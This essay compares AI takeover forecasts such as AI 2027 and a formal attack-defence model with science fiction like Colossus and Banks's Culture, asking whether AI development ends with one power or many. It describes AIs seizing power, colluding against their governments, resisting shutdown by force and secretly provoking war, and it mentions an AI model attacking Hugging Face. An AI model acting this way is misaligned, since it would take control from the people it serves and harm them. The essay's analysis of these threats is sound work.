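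Criminals use published AI models to attack shops, transport networks and local governments. Protesters fill major capitals, but nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Rival powers often ignore attacks on each other, and the United States causes billions of dollars in collateral damage when it shuts down infected servers. Eventually America, the EU and China pass matching laws against publishing the largest models. Companies with closed models then sell protection to small businesses, which resent paying an industry that helped create the threat.

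Humans stay in charge in this ending. The AIs are powerful tools for hackers but don't pursue goals of their own, and governments keep their armies and the power to make laws. The world remains multipolar, with more crime, less trust and constant vigilance.

Another CFG scenario, "Big AI", has fewer competitors. Crises over faked videos push the United States toward restricting open models in 2027, and a few companies come to control the AI that people use for planning, writing and conversation. In the ending "Silicon blackmail", a handful of firms have so much control over AI that governments can't challenge them. If those firms stayed independent of one another, the world would still have several powers, but citizens would have no vote in any of them.

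## One mind or many in science fiction

Novelists were writing about rival AIs that join forces against their owners more than fifty years before *AI 2027*. Science fiction also has single godlike AIs, feuding factions of AIs, and a society of trillions that no single AI commands. A novelist needs an ending that works as a story, whether or not it is likely. But every such plot has to include a cause that leaves the world with one mind or several, so the plots can be compared with the forecasts.

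### Machines that merge

In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), the United States of North America gives a computer under the Rocky Mountains irreversible control of its nuclear weapons, because an unemotional machine seems safer than people. Colossus soon announces that the Soviet Union has a similar system, Guardian, and asks for a link to it, and both governments agree. The computers start with mathematics and are soon exchanging scientific theories too fast for anyone to follow.

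The two leaders become alarmed and agree to cut the link between Colossus and Guardian. Colossus then fires a missile at the Soviet Union, Guardian fires one at Texas, and both refuse to shoot the missiles down until the link is restored. The leaders give in. Their cooperation comes too late because each government has already given up the means of overruling its own machine.

In the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, Colossus announces that it has merged with Guardian and orders both governments to aim their missiles at countries it doesn't yet control. Its designer, Charles Forbin, reasons that its only real power is the missiles, so the governments secretly start replacing the detonators with fakes. Colossus notices and sets off two warheads, killing thousands. It can defeat any challenge and plans to clear Crete of its 500,000 people to make room for a bigger computer, so it is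 a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

Colossus and Guardian can merge without a treaty, or a new AI like Consensus-1 to enforce one, because they have much the same job and so have nothing to divide. Two AIs with different goals would have to bargain first.

In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), the United States, the Soviet Union and China each build a machine to run a world war too big for human commanders. The American machine, which calls itself AM, becomes conscious, absorbs the other two, and kills everyone except five people, whom it tortures for 109 years. The narrator, Ted, realizes that AM can stop its captives from killing themselves but not from killing each other. He and another captive, Ellen, kill the other three, and then he kills her. That leaves Ted to what LitCharts' *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* calls "an eternity alone, tormented inside AM".

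The 1974 essay *Manacle Forged Minds* groups Ellison's story with the HAL episode of *2001: A Space Odyssey* as warnings about human hubris. In that reading, the danger lies in building such a mind at all. The merger also adds the danger Bostrom sees in a singleton that goes wrong, which is that no other power is left to rescue anybody.

In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), a wealthy family planned an AI in two halves, Wintermute and Neuromancer. Wintermute has a built-in need to join its other half, but the law severely restricts AIs, so Wintermute recruits criminals to help. One of them, a hacker named Case, breaks through Neuromancer's defenses with a Chinese military virus, and he and his partner Molly pressure a member of the family into saying a password. The halves merge into a new mind that spans all of cyberspace.

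The merged mind doesn't take over the world, however. Case goes back to hacking, and in the sequel, *Count Zero* (1986), multinational corporations and a few very rich people are still fighting for control. Seven years after the union, the merged mind has also split into several AIs that present themselves as Haitian voodoo gods. Gibson's merger changes the number of minds without changing who has hard power, whereas in *Colossus* the machines had the missiles before they merged.

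### Guardians and gods

A single mind can also grow without meeting a rival. In Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956), people ask a series of increasingly powerful computers how to reverse entropy, the gradual running down of the universe. Each computer replies that it doesn't have enough data. Human minds eventually fuse with the last computer, called AC. Long after the stars have died, AC finds the answer and says, "Let there be light!" This line puts AC in the place of the God of Genesis, so it works only if AC is alone.

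Roger Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* reaches a machine god much faster. Prime Intellect is a computer that must obey Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot from harming a human or letting one come to harm. It discovers how to rewrite physical reality and uses this to abolish death. As in the stories by Branwen and Clymer, and the story of Sable, nobody has time to build a competitor. Prime Intellect means well, but people who can't die or be hurt find little point in living, and its rule ends only after two of them confront it with what it has done.

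### Stories with several machines

Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) divides the world into four regions, each with a Machine that runs its economy. Small errors appear, and the World Coordinator suspects that an anti-Machine movement is causing them by ignoring the Machines' instructions. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin explains that the Machines already account for this disobedience and make the errors deliberately to reduce their opponents' influence. The Machines have extended the First Law to humanity as a whole, and they reason that losing them would harm humanity.

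The four Machines follow one policy because the same law binds them all. The regions keep their governments, and no one has to use military force. If we count by hard power, the four Machines amount to a single ruler. Kanta Dihal, who studies AI in fiction, calls the Laws "a storytelling device" in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, which also mentions that a US Navy report referred to them. The story depends on this device, since four Machines with different goals might have sabotaged each other.

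In Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* series, the AIs of the TechnoCore can't act as one because their factions disagree about what to do with humanity. The Stables want to keep living alongside people, the Volatiles want to get rid of them, and the Ultimates will sacrifice almost anything to build a god, the Ultimate Intelligence. In the second book, human leaders destroy the network of portals between planets, where the Core has hidden itself.

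Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) is closer to the multipolar failure stories. Companies that run as software evolve into minds with an economy that humans can't understand or take part in. These minds take apart the inner planets to build computers, and the humans move outward to escape. Nobody wins a war, and no central ruler appears.

The television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) starts with a single surveillance AI, the Machine. A rival, Samaritan, later comes online and begins to manage society by force. In the finale, the Machine's builder releases a virus that cripples both, and a copy of the Machine defeats the last copy of Samaritan. The Machine is again the only such AI, and it does not want to rule.

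### What keeps the Culture's Minds apart

Iain M. Banks wrote eight or nine novels, depending on how one counts, about the Culture, a galaxy-wide civilization of about 30 trillion people. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), produced with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, calls the novels the most sustained fictional picture of a society under "benevolent distributed AI". These AIs, the Minds, run starships and artificial worlds, and The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* says they govern the places where the Culture's citizens live.

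In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) explains why his fictional future has many powers instead of one. His main reason is that rebels are harder to control in space than on a planet, where a state can surround them and starve them out. A ship or habitat in deep space has to be nearly self-sufficient, so a state that wants to control it can do little except destroy it, which leaves nothing worth controlling. Banks also thinks that killing rebels creates more of them. A breakaway movement needs to succeed only once, so a government with a 90% chance of crushing each revolt would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten.

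By contrast, Colossus and Guardian are on the same planet, within range of each other's missiles, and so is everyone they rule.

Knowledge in the Culture is as widely spread as territory. The largest ships, the General Systems Vehicles, each carry millions of inhabitants and everything the Culture knows. Banks says that one of these ships can do alone anything the Culture can do anywhere, and he compares its abilities to those of a large state or even a whole planet. No Mind controls a factory or a secret that the others can't do without. By contrast, the coalition that Aschenbrenner proposes would have its main datacenters in one country.

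Banks's third reason is that Minds want to live, to experience things and to understand them, because their designers, nearly always other AIs, make them that way. He argues that such a mind would find a uniform universe unbearable because there would be nothing left to discover. A Mind would think it mad and, even worse, boring for a machine to fill the galaxy with copies of itself.

This is a weaker argument than the one about geography, because it applies only to AIs with those desires. An AI that wanted as many copies of itself as possible wouldn't be bored by them. Banks says such machines appear now and then, probably by accident, but rarely last against minds with broader interests, which would rather change the machines' software a little and make friends. So the Culture also depends on the minds with broader interests being stronger.

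Slow technological change also helps prevent any one Mind from dominating, though Banks doesn't offer it as a reason. He told the researcher Jude Roberts (2014) that the Culture in the novels is in a "mature-technology state", thousands of years after its founding. It is past the period when a short lead could be decisive. If the Minds' abilities doubled only once in a thousand years, for example, a Mind ten years ahead would be less than 1% more capable than the rest.

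Banks doesn't describe that period in detail. He calls the first break with states and companies the most vulnerable point in the Culture's history and assumes that earlier attempts failed. When Roberts asked how much conflict there had been, he answered, "A lot, probably." He had never worked it out, partly so that he could set a story in that period one day. Banks therefore imagines many powerful AIs living together but explains little about how to reach that point.

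| | Colossus and Guardian | AM | The Culture's Minds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original purpose | Prevent nuclear war | Fight a world war | Experience and understand |
| How several became one | Linked and fused | One absorbed the others | They didn't |
| Where they are | Fixed sites on Earth | Tunnels throughout the Earth | Ships and habitats across the galaxy |
| Can a member leave? | Neither tries to | No | Yes |
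| Rivals outside | None at first | None | Dozens of major civilizations |

### Whether the Minds amount to one ruler

Banks writes that the levers of power in the Culture are "extremely widely distributed, and very short", though the Culture agrees on so much that it might look like one power with many bodies. It has no laws, only manners. Any citizen, human or machine, can propose a vote on any issue, and everyone affected has one vote.

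Humans in Banks's Culture have less influence than their votes suggest. A Mind or another supervising machine usually carries out what the voters decide, while humans take turns as liaison officers. On a starship, where the Mind is in effect the ship, even the most arrogant Minds "at least pretend to listen" to their passengers. Banks gives the humans on board a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". The Minds are the independent holders of hard power, because the humans couldn't force them to keep holding votes.

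The clearest evidence that the Culture's ships and habitats are separate powers is that they split over going to war with the Idirans. They voted independently on whether to fight just before the war, and the minority declared itself neutral. Much of that minority never came back, and millions of ships, hundreds of the ring-shaped habitats called Orbitals, and whole star systems still belong to this Peace faction. Bostrom judges a treaty body by whether its members can break away, and the Peace faction did so with all its ships and knowledge. The Culture therefore lacks the guarantee that the entente's supporters want, that no rival superintelligence will ever appear outside the group.

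The test was easy, though, because pacifists pose little threat to those they leave behind. Banks is stricter with people who want power. Someone who hopes to become emperor of a backward planet is free to fly there in their own ship, but Contact, the part of the Culture that deals with other civilizations, may follow and stop them from doing harm. People who leave the Culture for good lose access to its technology, and Contact makes sure they don't start out with too great an advantage. A group of Minds that left to found an empire would presumably meet much more resistance than the Peace faction did.

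The Minds also correct one another. An AI that turns out to have a dangerous personality can choose cooperative redesign, a smaller role or supervised exile. This arrangement resembles Bostrom's example of a singleton held together by a shared moral code. The Minds continue to share a code because AIs design new AIs within the same broad limits.

Even so, the code allows serious disagreement. In Banks's *Excession* (1996), several Minds think a cruel neighboring civilization needs stopping. They can't simply order the rest of the Culture to fight, so they secretly provoke a war, and other Minds work to expose them.

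The Culture is not a singleton, because even when its Minds agree, they can't overrule the rest of the galaxy. Banks counts a few dozen major spacefaring civilizations and hundreds of minor ones, and the Idirans were strong enough to fight the Culture in a long war. The case would be harder if the Culture were alone in the galaxy. The Peace faction's departure would still count against calling it a singleton, unless the majority was strong enough to bring the faction back and chose not to.

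The Culture could also be wrong as a whole. In *Look to Windward* (2000), its interference sets off a civil war among the Chelgrians. Banks told Roberts that the Culture at least admits the mistake and uses it to improve the statistics that guide later interventions. The victims couldn't have forced it to do either, and anyone who lives beside a much stronger, well-meaning power is in the same position.

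### Why one villain is easier to write

The Royal Society report draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts, who found that stories favor conflict, since little happens in a world where nothing goes wrong. Film and television also need characters with bodies and voices that actors can play. A single hostile AI meets both needs because it can be one character with one aim, and the audience knows whom the heroes have to beat.

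*Artificial intelligence in fiction* (Hermann, 2021) argues that writers invent AIs to suit the kind of story they want to tell. Hermann describes two main storylines in films, one in which a robot tries to become human or pass for one, and another in which a computer system wants to rule humanity. She reads all-powerful systems such as Colossus, or Skynet in the *Terminator* films, as images of dictatorship and of how helpless people feel before large organizations. If that is right, Colossus is one mind because a dictator is one person, and the ending of its story isn't evidence about how AIs would behave.

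Hermann also reports a 2019 survey in which Germans named the best-known and most influential fictional AIs. The winners included the Terminator, R2-D2, the talking car KITT and Data from *Star Trek*. All are individual characters rather than societies of machines.

Scholars who sort AI stories by theme tend not to consider how many AIs the stories contain. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and identified four hopes, each paired with a matching fear. One pair is the hope that AI will give its owners power over others and the fear that it will rise up against them. The others concern long life, freedom from work, and the satisfaction of desires. None of these hopes and fears depends on whether there is one AI or many. Several of the scholars interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*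 thought that the dominant stories reinforce a picture of humans against machines. That picture leaves little room for conflict between machines.

Financial incentives have the same effect. The Royal Society report quotes the film director Lana Wachowski complaining that studios approve new films based on past ones. *Terminator* came out in 1984, and by 2018 a sixth film was on the way.

Long series often end up with more than one powerful mind. Colossus has no equal to fight once it rules the Earth, so Jones brought in Martians in the sequels. They arrive after Colossus is disabled and demand half of the Earth's oxygen. Gibson's merged mind breaks up between the first book and the second, and *Person of Interest* introduced Samaritan after two seasons. The *Terminator* films need only one AI because human rebels, helped by time travel, keep the fight going.

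The Culture began as what Banks called a "single-use solution" to a problem in *Use of Weapons*. He wanted his brilliant warrior, Zakalwe, to work for the good side, so he invented a decent society that was willing to use such people. The Culture can satisfy every desire at home except the wish to be useful, so its agents interfere in other societies, where there is plenty of conflict. This arrangement requires other civilizations in the galaxy, though it doesn't strictly require more than one Mind.

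Banks's choice of many Minds comes more from his politics. He told Roberts that he was at his "most didactic" in the novels, and in his essay he argues that planet-bound forms of power can't survive long in space. He calls the result "socialism within, anarchy without". He wrote many Minds partly to make a political argument and partly because it made plotting easier, and neither reason shows that real AIs would stay separate.

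Forecast writers face some of the same pressures. Yudkowsky and Soares gave Sable no equals, and Steven ended with a treaty, partly because the alternatives were harder to write. Hanson's jibe about super-villain comics is therefore a fair warning about what makes a good story, but a weak argument against the forecast, because a familiar plot can still come true.

### What forecasters owe to fiction

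Amodei is the most open about his reading. He took the title of *Machines of Loving Grace* from a poem by Richard Brautigan, and although he wanted the essay to avoid the baggage of science fiction, he ends it with Banks's *The Player of Games* (1988). In the novel, a game player from the Culture visits a brutal empire that chooses its emperor through a complex game, and he beats the emperor by playing in a way that reflects the Culture's values. Amodei uses this to suggest that fairness and cooperation can win even under rules that a ruthless society designed. *The Adolescence of Technology* opens with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence.

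Amodei borrows a claim about values from Banks, but not the Culture's loose structure. In the novel, the Culture sends its player to the empire hoping to bring down the regime. Amodei doesn't dwell on this, but it is close to what he later urged democracies to do to autocracies. He doesn't credit Banks with the idea, and governments were undermining each other long before either of them wrote.

The same caution applies to *Colossus* and *AI 2027*. In both, an American AI and its foreign rival reach an understanding that their governments can't follow, then use the threat from each side to control the other. Kokotajlo and colleagues could have arrived at this idea without the novel, because any writer who puts machines in charge of two hostile states' weapons has to decide whether the machines will fight or cooperate.

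Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, argues more broadly that the idea of AI as a threat to human existence began in fiction and that people now take it too literally. Hermann (2021) similarly thinks that stories about machines with a will of their own distract from real harms, such as surveillance by governments and companies. Those stories have been harder to dismiss since an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face in 2026. A forecast can also rest on good evidence even if its idea began in fiction. Readers can check this by setting aside the characters and plot and asking what reason remains for expecting one winner or several.

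## The assumptions that separate the endings

Without its characters and plot, a scenario is a set of assumptions that leads to an ending. The table lists six of these assumptions for each main text, then the number of powers left at the end. A dagger marks an entry that the text implies but does not state.

| Text | Takeoff | Lead | Copying a rival's advances | What the balance favors | Binding deals between AIs | Alignment | Powers at the end |
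| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Superintelligence* | Minutes to years | Months | Too slow to help† | Attack† | Not needed | Fails by default | One |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Fast† | Nobody is close to Sable | Too slow to help† | Attack† | Not needed | Fails | One |
| *AI 2027*, race | 9 months | 2–3 months | One big theft, then little | Attack† | Yes | Fails on both sides | One |
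| *AI 2027*, slowdown | 13 months | Lost, then regained | One big theft, then little | Unclear | Yes | Succeeds in America only | One |
| *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* | Fast | One month among US companies | Two big thefts | Defense, narrowly† | Yes | Succeeds for one AI of three | One |
| *Situational Awareness* | About a year | Two years, if America keeps its secrets | Easy until laboratories lock down | Attack | Play no part† | Succeeds, given time | One |
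| Amodei's essays | Faster in the 2026 essays than in 2024 | Clear, length not given | Slowed by chip controls | Attack, unless nuclear deterrence holds | Play no part† | Uncertain | One coalition |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | About a decade | Kept near zero | Publication is compulsory | Attack on datacenters, by design | Yes | Succeeds | Several, then perhaps one† |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Slow enough to detect† | Rivals cut it short | Unimportant† | Attack on datacenters | Play no part† | Unsettled | Several |
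| *The Age of Em* | About a decade | Short | Easy | Neither† | Contracts within a city | Ems keep human values | Many |
| *What failure looks like* | Years† | None | Easy† | Attack, in a crisis† | Open | Fails | Many |
| Critch's production web | Under two years in the fastest version | None | Easy | Defense, once factories have fortifications | Partial | Partial | Three in the fastest version |
| *Colossus* | Days | None | The machines share everything | Attack | Not needed | Fails | One |
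| The Culture novels | Long over | Negligible† | The Minds share everything | Defense, because ships can leave | Not needed† | Succeeds | Many |

Alignment has little to do with the number of powers. It succeeds in the Culture and in *AI 2040* and fails in *Colossus* and in Christiano's story, so both results occur with one power and with many. Alignment mostly determines whether humans have any say in what the powers do.

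Whether the AIs can make binding deals matters more to how a scenario ends. They can in four of the scenarios in the table. Three of those end with one power, and the fourth, *AI 2040*, may too.

The effect of easy attack depends on the target. In Bostrom's story, attack is easy enough that the leader can disarm everyone else for good. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, attack is also easy, but the targets are datacenters that every major state can hit, which keeps anyone from getting far enough ahead to win.

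### A model of who wins

*The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, turns some of these assumptions into a formal model. The draft seems to be the latest version, since the Center for AI Safety's profile page for Cameron Kirk-Giannini lists it without a journal but gives one for another paper by the pair.

In the simplest version there are two AIs. The first attacks as soon as it can, and the second tries to get its defenses up in time. Four quantities describe the contest:

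- takeoff time: how long each AI needs, once it exists, to start acting on its own and become able to attack or defend
- lag: how much later the second AI starts its takeoff
- attack time: how long the first AI then needs to plan and carry out an attack
- defense time: how long the second AI then needs to prepare a defense

The first AI can strike after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The second is safe after the lag, plus its takeoff time, plus its defense time. Takeoff time is the same on both sides, so it cancels out. One AI wins if

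attack time < lag + defense time

Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defense takes 50 and the lag is 51. The first AI wins by a single day, 100 against 101. If both AIs had less computing power and needed half as long again for everything, the attack would take 150 days and the defense 75. The second AI would then be safe after 126 days, and there would be two powers. (The numbers are the paper's own, but it gives no units.)

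Nobody knows the real values, so the model also works with probabilities. If the lag averages 60 days, an attack six days and a defense three days, one AI is almost certain to win. If the lag averages 15 days and an attack 30, with a defense still at three, its chance of winning falls to about 0.3%.

A single winner is guaranteed if either the lag or the defense time is longer than the attack time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both conditions are fairly likely. Their evidence on defense comes from computer security. If attacker and defender each have the budget to find only one flaw in a system, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker gets in. With a large enough budget, the defender can find nearly all the flaws and may gain the advantage.

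Later versions of the model let each AI decide what to do. The leading AI is less likely to attack if it would lose a trading partner or face retaliation should the attack fail. An AI that doesn't know whether it is first has a good reason to defend itself, because an older AI could strike it while it was preparing its own attack. Having more AIs also makes a single winner less likely, since the winner would have to beat all the others.

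Sarah Kreps reaches the opposite conclusion about uncertainty, at least for states. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that the most dangerous period is before very capable AI arrives, when governments can only guess at each other's progress and may miscalculate. The conclusions differ because good information prevents wars mainly by helping the two sides find a deal, and the model assumes that AIs can't make deals.

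### Does the speed of takeoff matter?

Takeoff time cancels out in the model, which is surprising because so many of the single-winner stories depend on speed. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss an example from Bostrom in which the leader is six months ahead. Each AI takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover, where it drives most of its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12, three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom concludes that this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. The model does not support this conclusion, because the shape of the takeoff changes neither the lag nor the time needed to attack or defend.

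But in the model, an attack on an undefended AI always succeeds, however close the attacker and target are in ability. The paper acknowledges that the shape of takeoff would matter if the odds of winning depended on relative strength.

Speed can also affect the outcome by shortening the attack. Suppose the defender lags by three months, an attack takes 24 months and a defense takes 12. The defender is safe after 15 months, so there are two powers. If both AIs worked 12 times as fast and the lag stayed the same, the attack would take two months and the defender would be safe only after four, so the leader would win. This is the computing-shortage example in reverse, and it fits the lead arithmetic in the single-winner stories.

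### Are several AIs safer?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a world with several AIs. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one AI takes over, humanity has a 10% chance of a good result. If many survive, about a tenth will be on humanity's side, and people might keep some influence as part of a coalition, as small states do. The main danger is endless war among the AIs, with humans as civilian casualties.

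If each of ten AIs independently had a 10% chance of being aligned, at least one would be aligned 65% of the time. One reader of *The Polarity Problem* doubted that results would be so mixed, because alignment methods will probably work either nearly always or hardly ever. If all ten AIs succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one is aligned is only 10%.

A commenter on *Multipolar AI is Underrated* pointed out that having more AIs makes it more likely that one is badly aligned. The commenter also thought that humans might decide a fight between two superintelligences by taking a side, even if they were too weak to defeat either one.

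Two related scenarios show that extra AIs do little for humanity if their developers all make the same mistake. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the two AIs are both misaligned, so they cooperate and everyone dies. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, one of the three AIs is aligned, and humans keep the Earth and a quarter of space.

Starting more AI projects could still be a bad idea. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that more projects would make it harder to agree never to build power-seeking AIs, and harder to find and disable them. More varied designs might also need more than one method of alignment. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are more confident about measures such as using AI to find and repair security flaws before anyone attacks, which would also help against a single misaligned AI.

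### If the lead shrinks

Few writers have changed one assumption in their own scenario to see whether the ending stays the same. Where a writer has done this, the result appears below under the writer's name. The other results are inferences from each text's assumptions.

If the first AI led by only a few days, Bostrom's story and the story of Sable would probably end with several superintelligences, unless attack were faster than defense. In the model, when attack is faster, the first AI wins even if the lag is close to zero, so a close race prevents a single winner only where defenders can work quickly.

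Aschenbrenner's ending would change more. America couldn't dictate terms to an equally advanced China, and it would lose the months he wants to set aside for safety work. The likely result would be either two armed superpowers or AIs that neither government controls. Amodei's coalition could still exist, but outsiders would have less reason to accept its conditions.

*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* changes *AI 2027* by putting two American rivals one month behind OpenBrain, the leading company, and still ends with a single enforcer. The AIs Colossus and Guardian, which start as equals, also end up as one power by merging. A smaller lead may make a merger more likely, since neither side can be confident of winning a fight.

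The endings with many powers don't depend on anyone having a lead, but most would be at risk if one power gained one. Under Plan A, for example, a country that secretly got a year ahead could win in much the way Bostrom describes.

### If takeoff takes a decade

*AI 2040* makes this change deliberately. Thomas Larsen told Axios that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", and that companies in several countries would move toward superintelligence together.

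If takeoff were slow for technical reasons, with no treaty, and Bostrom's example took ten years instead of one, the leader would reach the crossover after 90 months and strong superintelligence after 120. A rival six months behind would reach the crossover in month 96, two years before the leader reached strong superintelligence, so by Bostrom's reasoning the leader would no longer have a decisive advantage.

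*AI 2027* goes from a superhuman coder in March 2027 to full superintelligence nine months later, in December. A two-month lead is 22% of that time but less than 2% of a decade. A decade would also give rivals many more chances to steal the leader's models. In the scenario, Chinese hackers take Agent-2 from about 25 servers at once in under two hours, and a ten-year project would have to prevent such a theft for all ten years. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that longer timelines let small developers catch up and give the advantages of open-source work time to accumulate.

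Aschenbrenner's ending changes as well, because without a rapid speed-up a two-year lead no longer amounts to decades of military progress. The Sable scenario might still end the same way. If there really is a boundary beyond which an AI can develop its own technologies, it hardly matters how many years pass before the first AI crosses it. The ending depends on how much later the second AI crosses.

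*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* suggests that the speed of takeoff matters more than its date, and that many of the scenario's events would play out similarly in 2030 or 2035.

If takeoff lasted a decade, the stories by Christiano and Critch would hardly change, and neither would Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual disempowerment. A decade gives institutions time to hand over their work to AI step by step. So a slow takeoff makes a single winner less likely, but it doesn't make people much safer unless they use the time to protect themselves.

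### If AIs can't make binding deals

Both endings of *AI 2027* depend on a binding deal to turn two powers into one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the commitment problem to rule out such deals, since a stronger AI could take the weaker one's concessions and attack anyway.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the same reasoning to conflicts between AIs and people. He expects both information failures and commitment problems, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the systems hard to interpret. Two superintelligences might understand each other better than people understand either of them, but if they didn't, they would face the same obstacles.

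In the race ending, Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 could still work together against humans as long as each needed the other's help. After that, there would be two misaligned powers, or one if they fought and one won. In the slowdown ending, the President would be left with the original plan of racing until America could crush China. That could lead to one power by conquest, a ruinous war or a standoff.

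*AI 2040* would keep its several powers after the handover but lose the guarantee that nobody can break the peace. The single-winner stories wouldn't change, since Sable has nobody to bargain with. Neither would mutual sabotage, which was meant for rivals who don't trust each other.

Conversely, if the three DAOs in Critch's fastest story could make binding agreements, they might build a shared successor instead of fortifying their sectors, and the story would end with one power. A reader of *The Polarity Problem* made the general point that if AIs can make agreements that are impossible to break, several of them become, in effect, one. The draft itself expects bargaining to favor a world with several powers, because the leader may prefer trade to war. Both can be right, because two powers that make a deal remain separate as long as either can leave it.

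### Leads in 2026

In June 2026, Cotra said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all been within a few months of each other, which doesn't support a long lead for any American company. That gap falls between the gaps in two of the scenarios. *AI 2027* puts the other American companies about six months behind OpenBrain in July 2027. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* puts the gap at one month, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026.

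Comparing released models can also hide a lead, because a company may not release its best model. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has released neither Agent-2 nor Agent-3 by May 2027, so anyone judging it by its public products would underestimate it.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make it easier for others to catch up. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists Meta's LLaMA and the models from the Chinese company DeepSeek among the reasons to expect a world with many developers. But it also notes that open models may not do much for progress at the frontier, and that America might gain more from them than China would.

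China's position depends heavily on chips, which American export controls restrict. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent works at only half OpenBrain's pace even after stealing Agent-2, mainly because it has half the computing power. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* puts DeepCent more than six months behind before the theft. These figures are assumptions about 2027.

### How fast AI was improving

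METR, an independent evaluator, measures AI progress by "time horizon", the length of the coding tasks an AI can handle, based on how long they would take a skilled human. *AI 2027* cites METR's finding that the horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. The scenario suggests that if the trend kept speeding up, AIs might by March 2027 succeed 80% of the time at tasks that would take a skilled human years.

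Going from an eight-hour task to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about eight doublings. At a steady four months each, that is 32 months, which is too slow for the scenario's date, so the date depends on the doublings getting faster. In July 2025 the team made its median forecast for a superhuman coder a year and a half later, though it still considered 2027 a serious possibility.

In *AI 2027*, AI makes algorithmic progress four times as fast as normal in March 2027. The scenario attributes half of normal progress to algorithms and half to computing power, so overall progress would be about 2.5 times as fast. Amodei said in September 2026 that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. That fits the direction the scenario expected, but a statement by the head of one company is weaker evidence than a measurement.

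Whether faster progress favors a single winner depends on who else has it. A company that doubled its speed while its rivals kept their old pace would gain a month of progress on them every month, but it would gain nothing if they sped up just as much.

### What a measured lead is worth

If we read Cotra's "few months" as three and use METR's doubling time of four months, the ratio from the single-winner stories is

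2^(3/4) ≈ 1.7

If the leader's AI can do tasks that take a person ten hours, its rival's can do tasks that take about six. A one-month gap gives a ratio of about 1.2, and a six-month gap gives 2.8. For a three-month gap to produce a ratio of 64, the doubling time would have to fall to half a month. These figures are rough because the gap is an informal estimate from 2026 and the doubling time comes from a trend METR measured before *AI 2027* came out.

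The ratio also depends on the choice of scale. Suppose the same two AIs take an exam, and the leader scores 90 points and its rival 88. The lead then looks like 2% on the exam and 70% on the other scale, and neither figure shows how a war would go.

Military strength depends on how many copies of an AI a country can run, how many drones its factories can build, and whether its commanders trust the AI enough to use it. China could have a slightly weaker AI but more factories, or an equally good AI but too few chips to run it widely. Nuclear weapons would further weaken the link between better AI and military strength if, as Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, AI can't overcome nuclear deterrence.

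Political power is even harder to infer from a benchmark. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all near the front in 2026, and none of them had an army. A government can take over a company's datacenters however high the company scores, as the President largely does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

Cotra's remark gives a rough estimate of the lag in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, at most a few months between American companies. Nobody has measured the model's attack time or defense time. A time horizon on coding tasks doesn't measure how long an AI would need to find every Chinese submarine, or how long China would need to hide them.

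## What an ending reveals about its author

Nobody has measured how long an AI would need to disarm a rival, so scenario writers have to use their own judgment. Readers can't tell from an ending alone whether its writer favors strong leaders (if it has one ruler) or markets (if it has many), because the writer may have chosen it to prompt readers to act or to finish the story.

Suppose half of all scenario writers expect a single winner, and 90% of those write a story with one. If only 10% of the other writers also write single-winner stories, a reader of such a story can be 90% sure that its writer expects a single winner. If 60% of the others write them because a single winner makes a simpler plot, the reader can be only 60% sure, hardly more than the 50% before reading the story.

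### How the AI 2027 team got two endings

Kokotajlo and colleagues say in *AI 2027* that they "weren't trying to reach any particular ending". They wrote one period at a time until the story ended, then scrapped it and did it again, and this process produced the race ending. They added the slowdown ending afterwards to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. A note to *AI 2027* says this was harder, because they were aiming for a good outcome from a difficult situation. The race ending is therefore better evidence of what they expected than the slowdown ending.

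In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland says the team tried for a while to write a version that would still end well if two or three months weren't enough to solve alignment. That required a longer slowdown, and they couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that allowed one and still seemed realistic. They kept a second ending partly because a single one might have made them look more confident than they were, and partly to appeal to a wider audience.

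Kokotajlo told Rodriguez in 2025 that the slowdown ending of AI 2027 was a "terrifying path" and not one to aim for, so its American-run world government was not the team's ideal.

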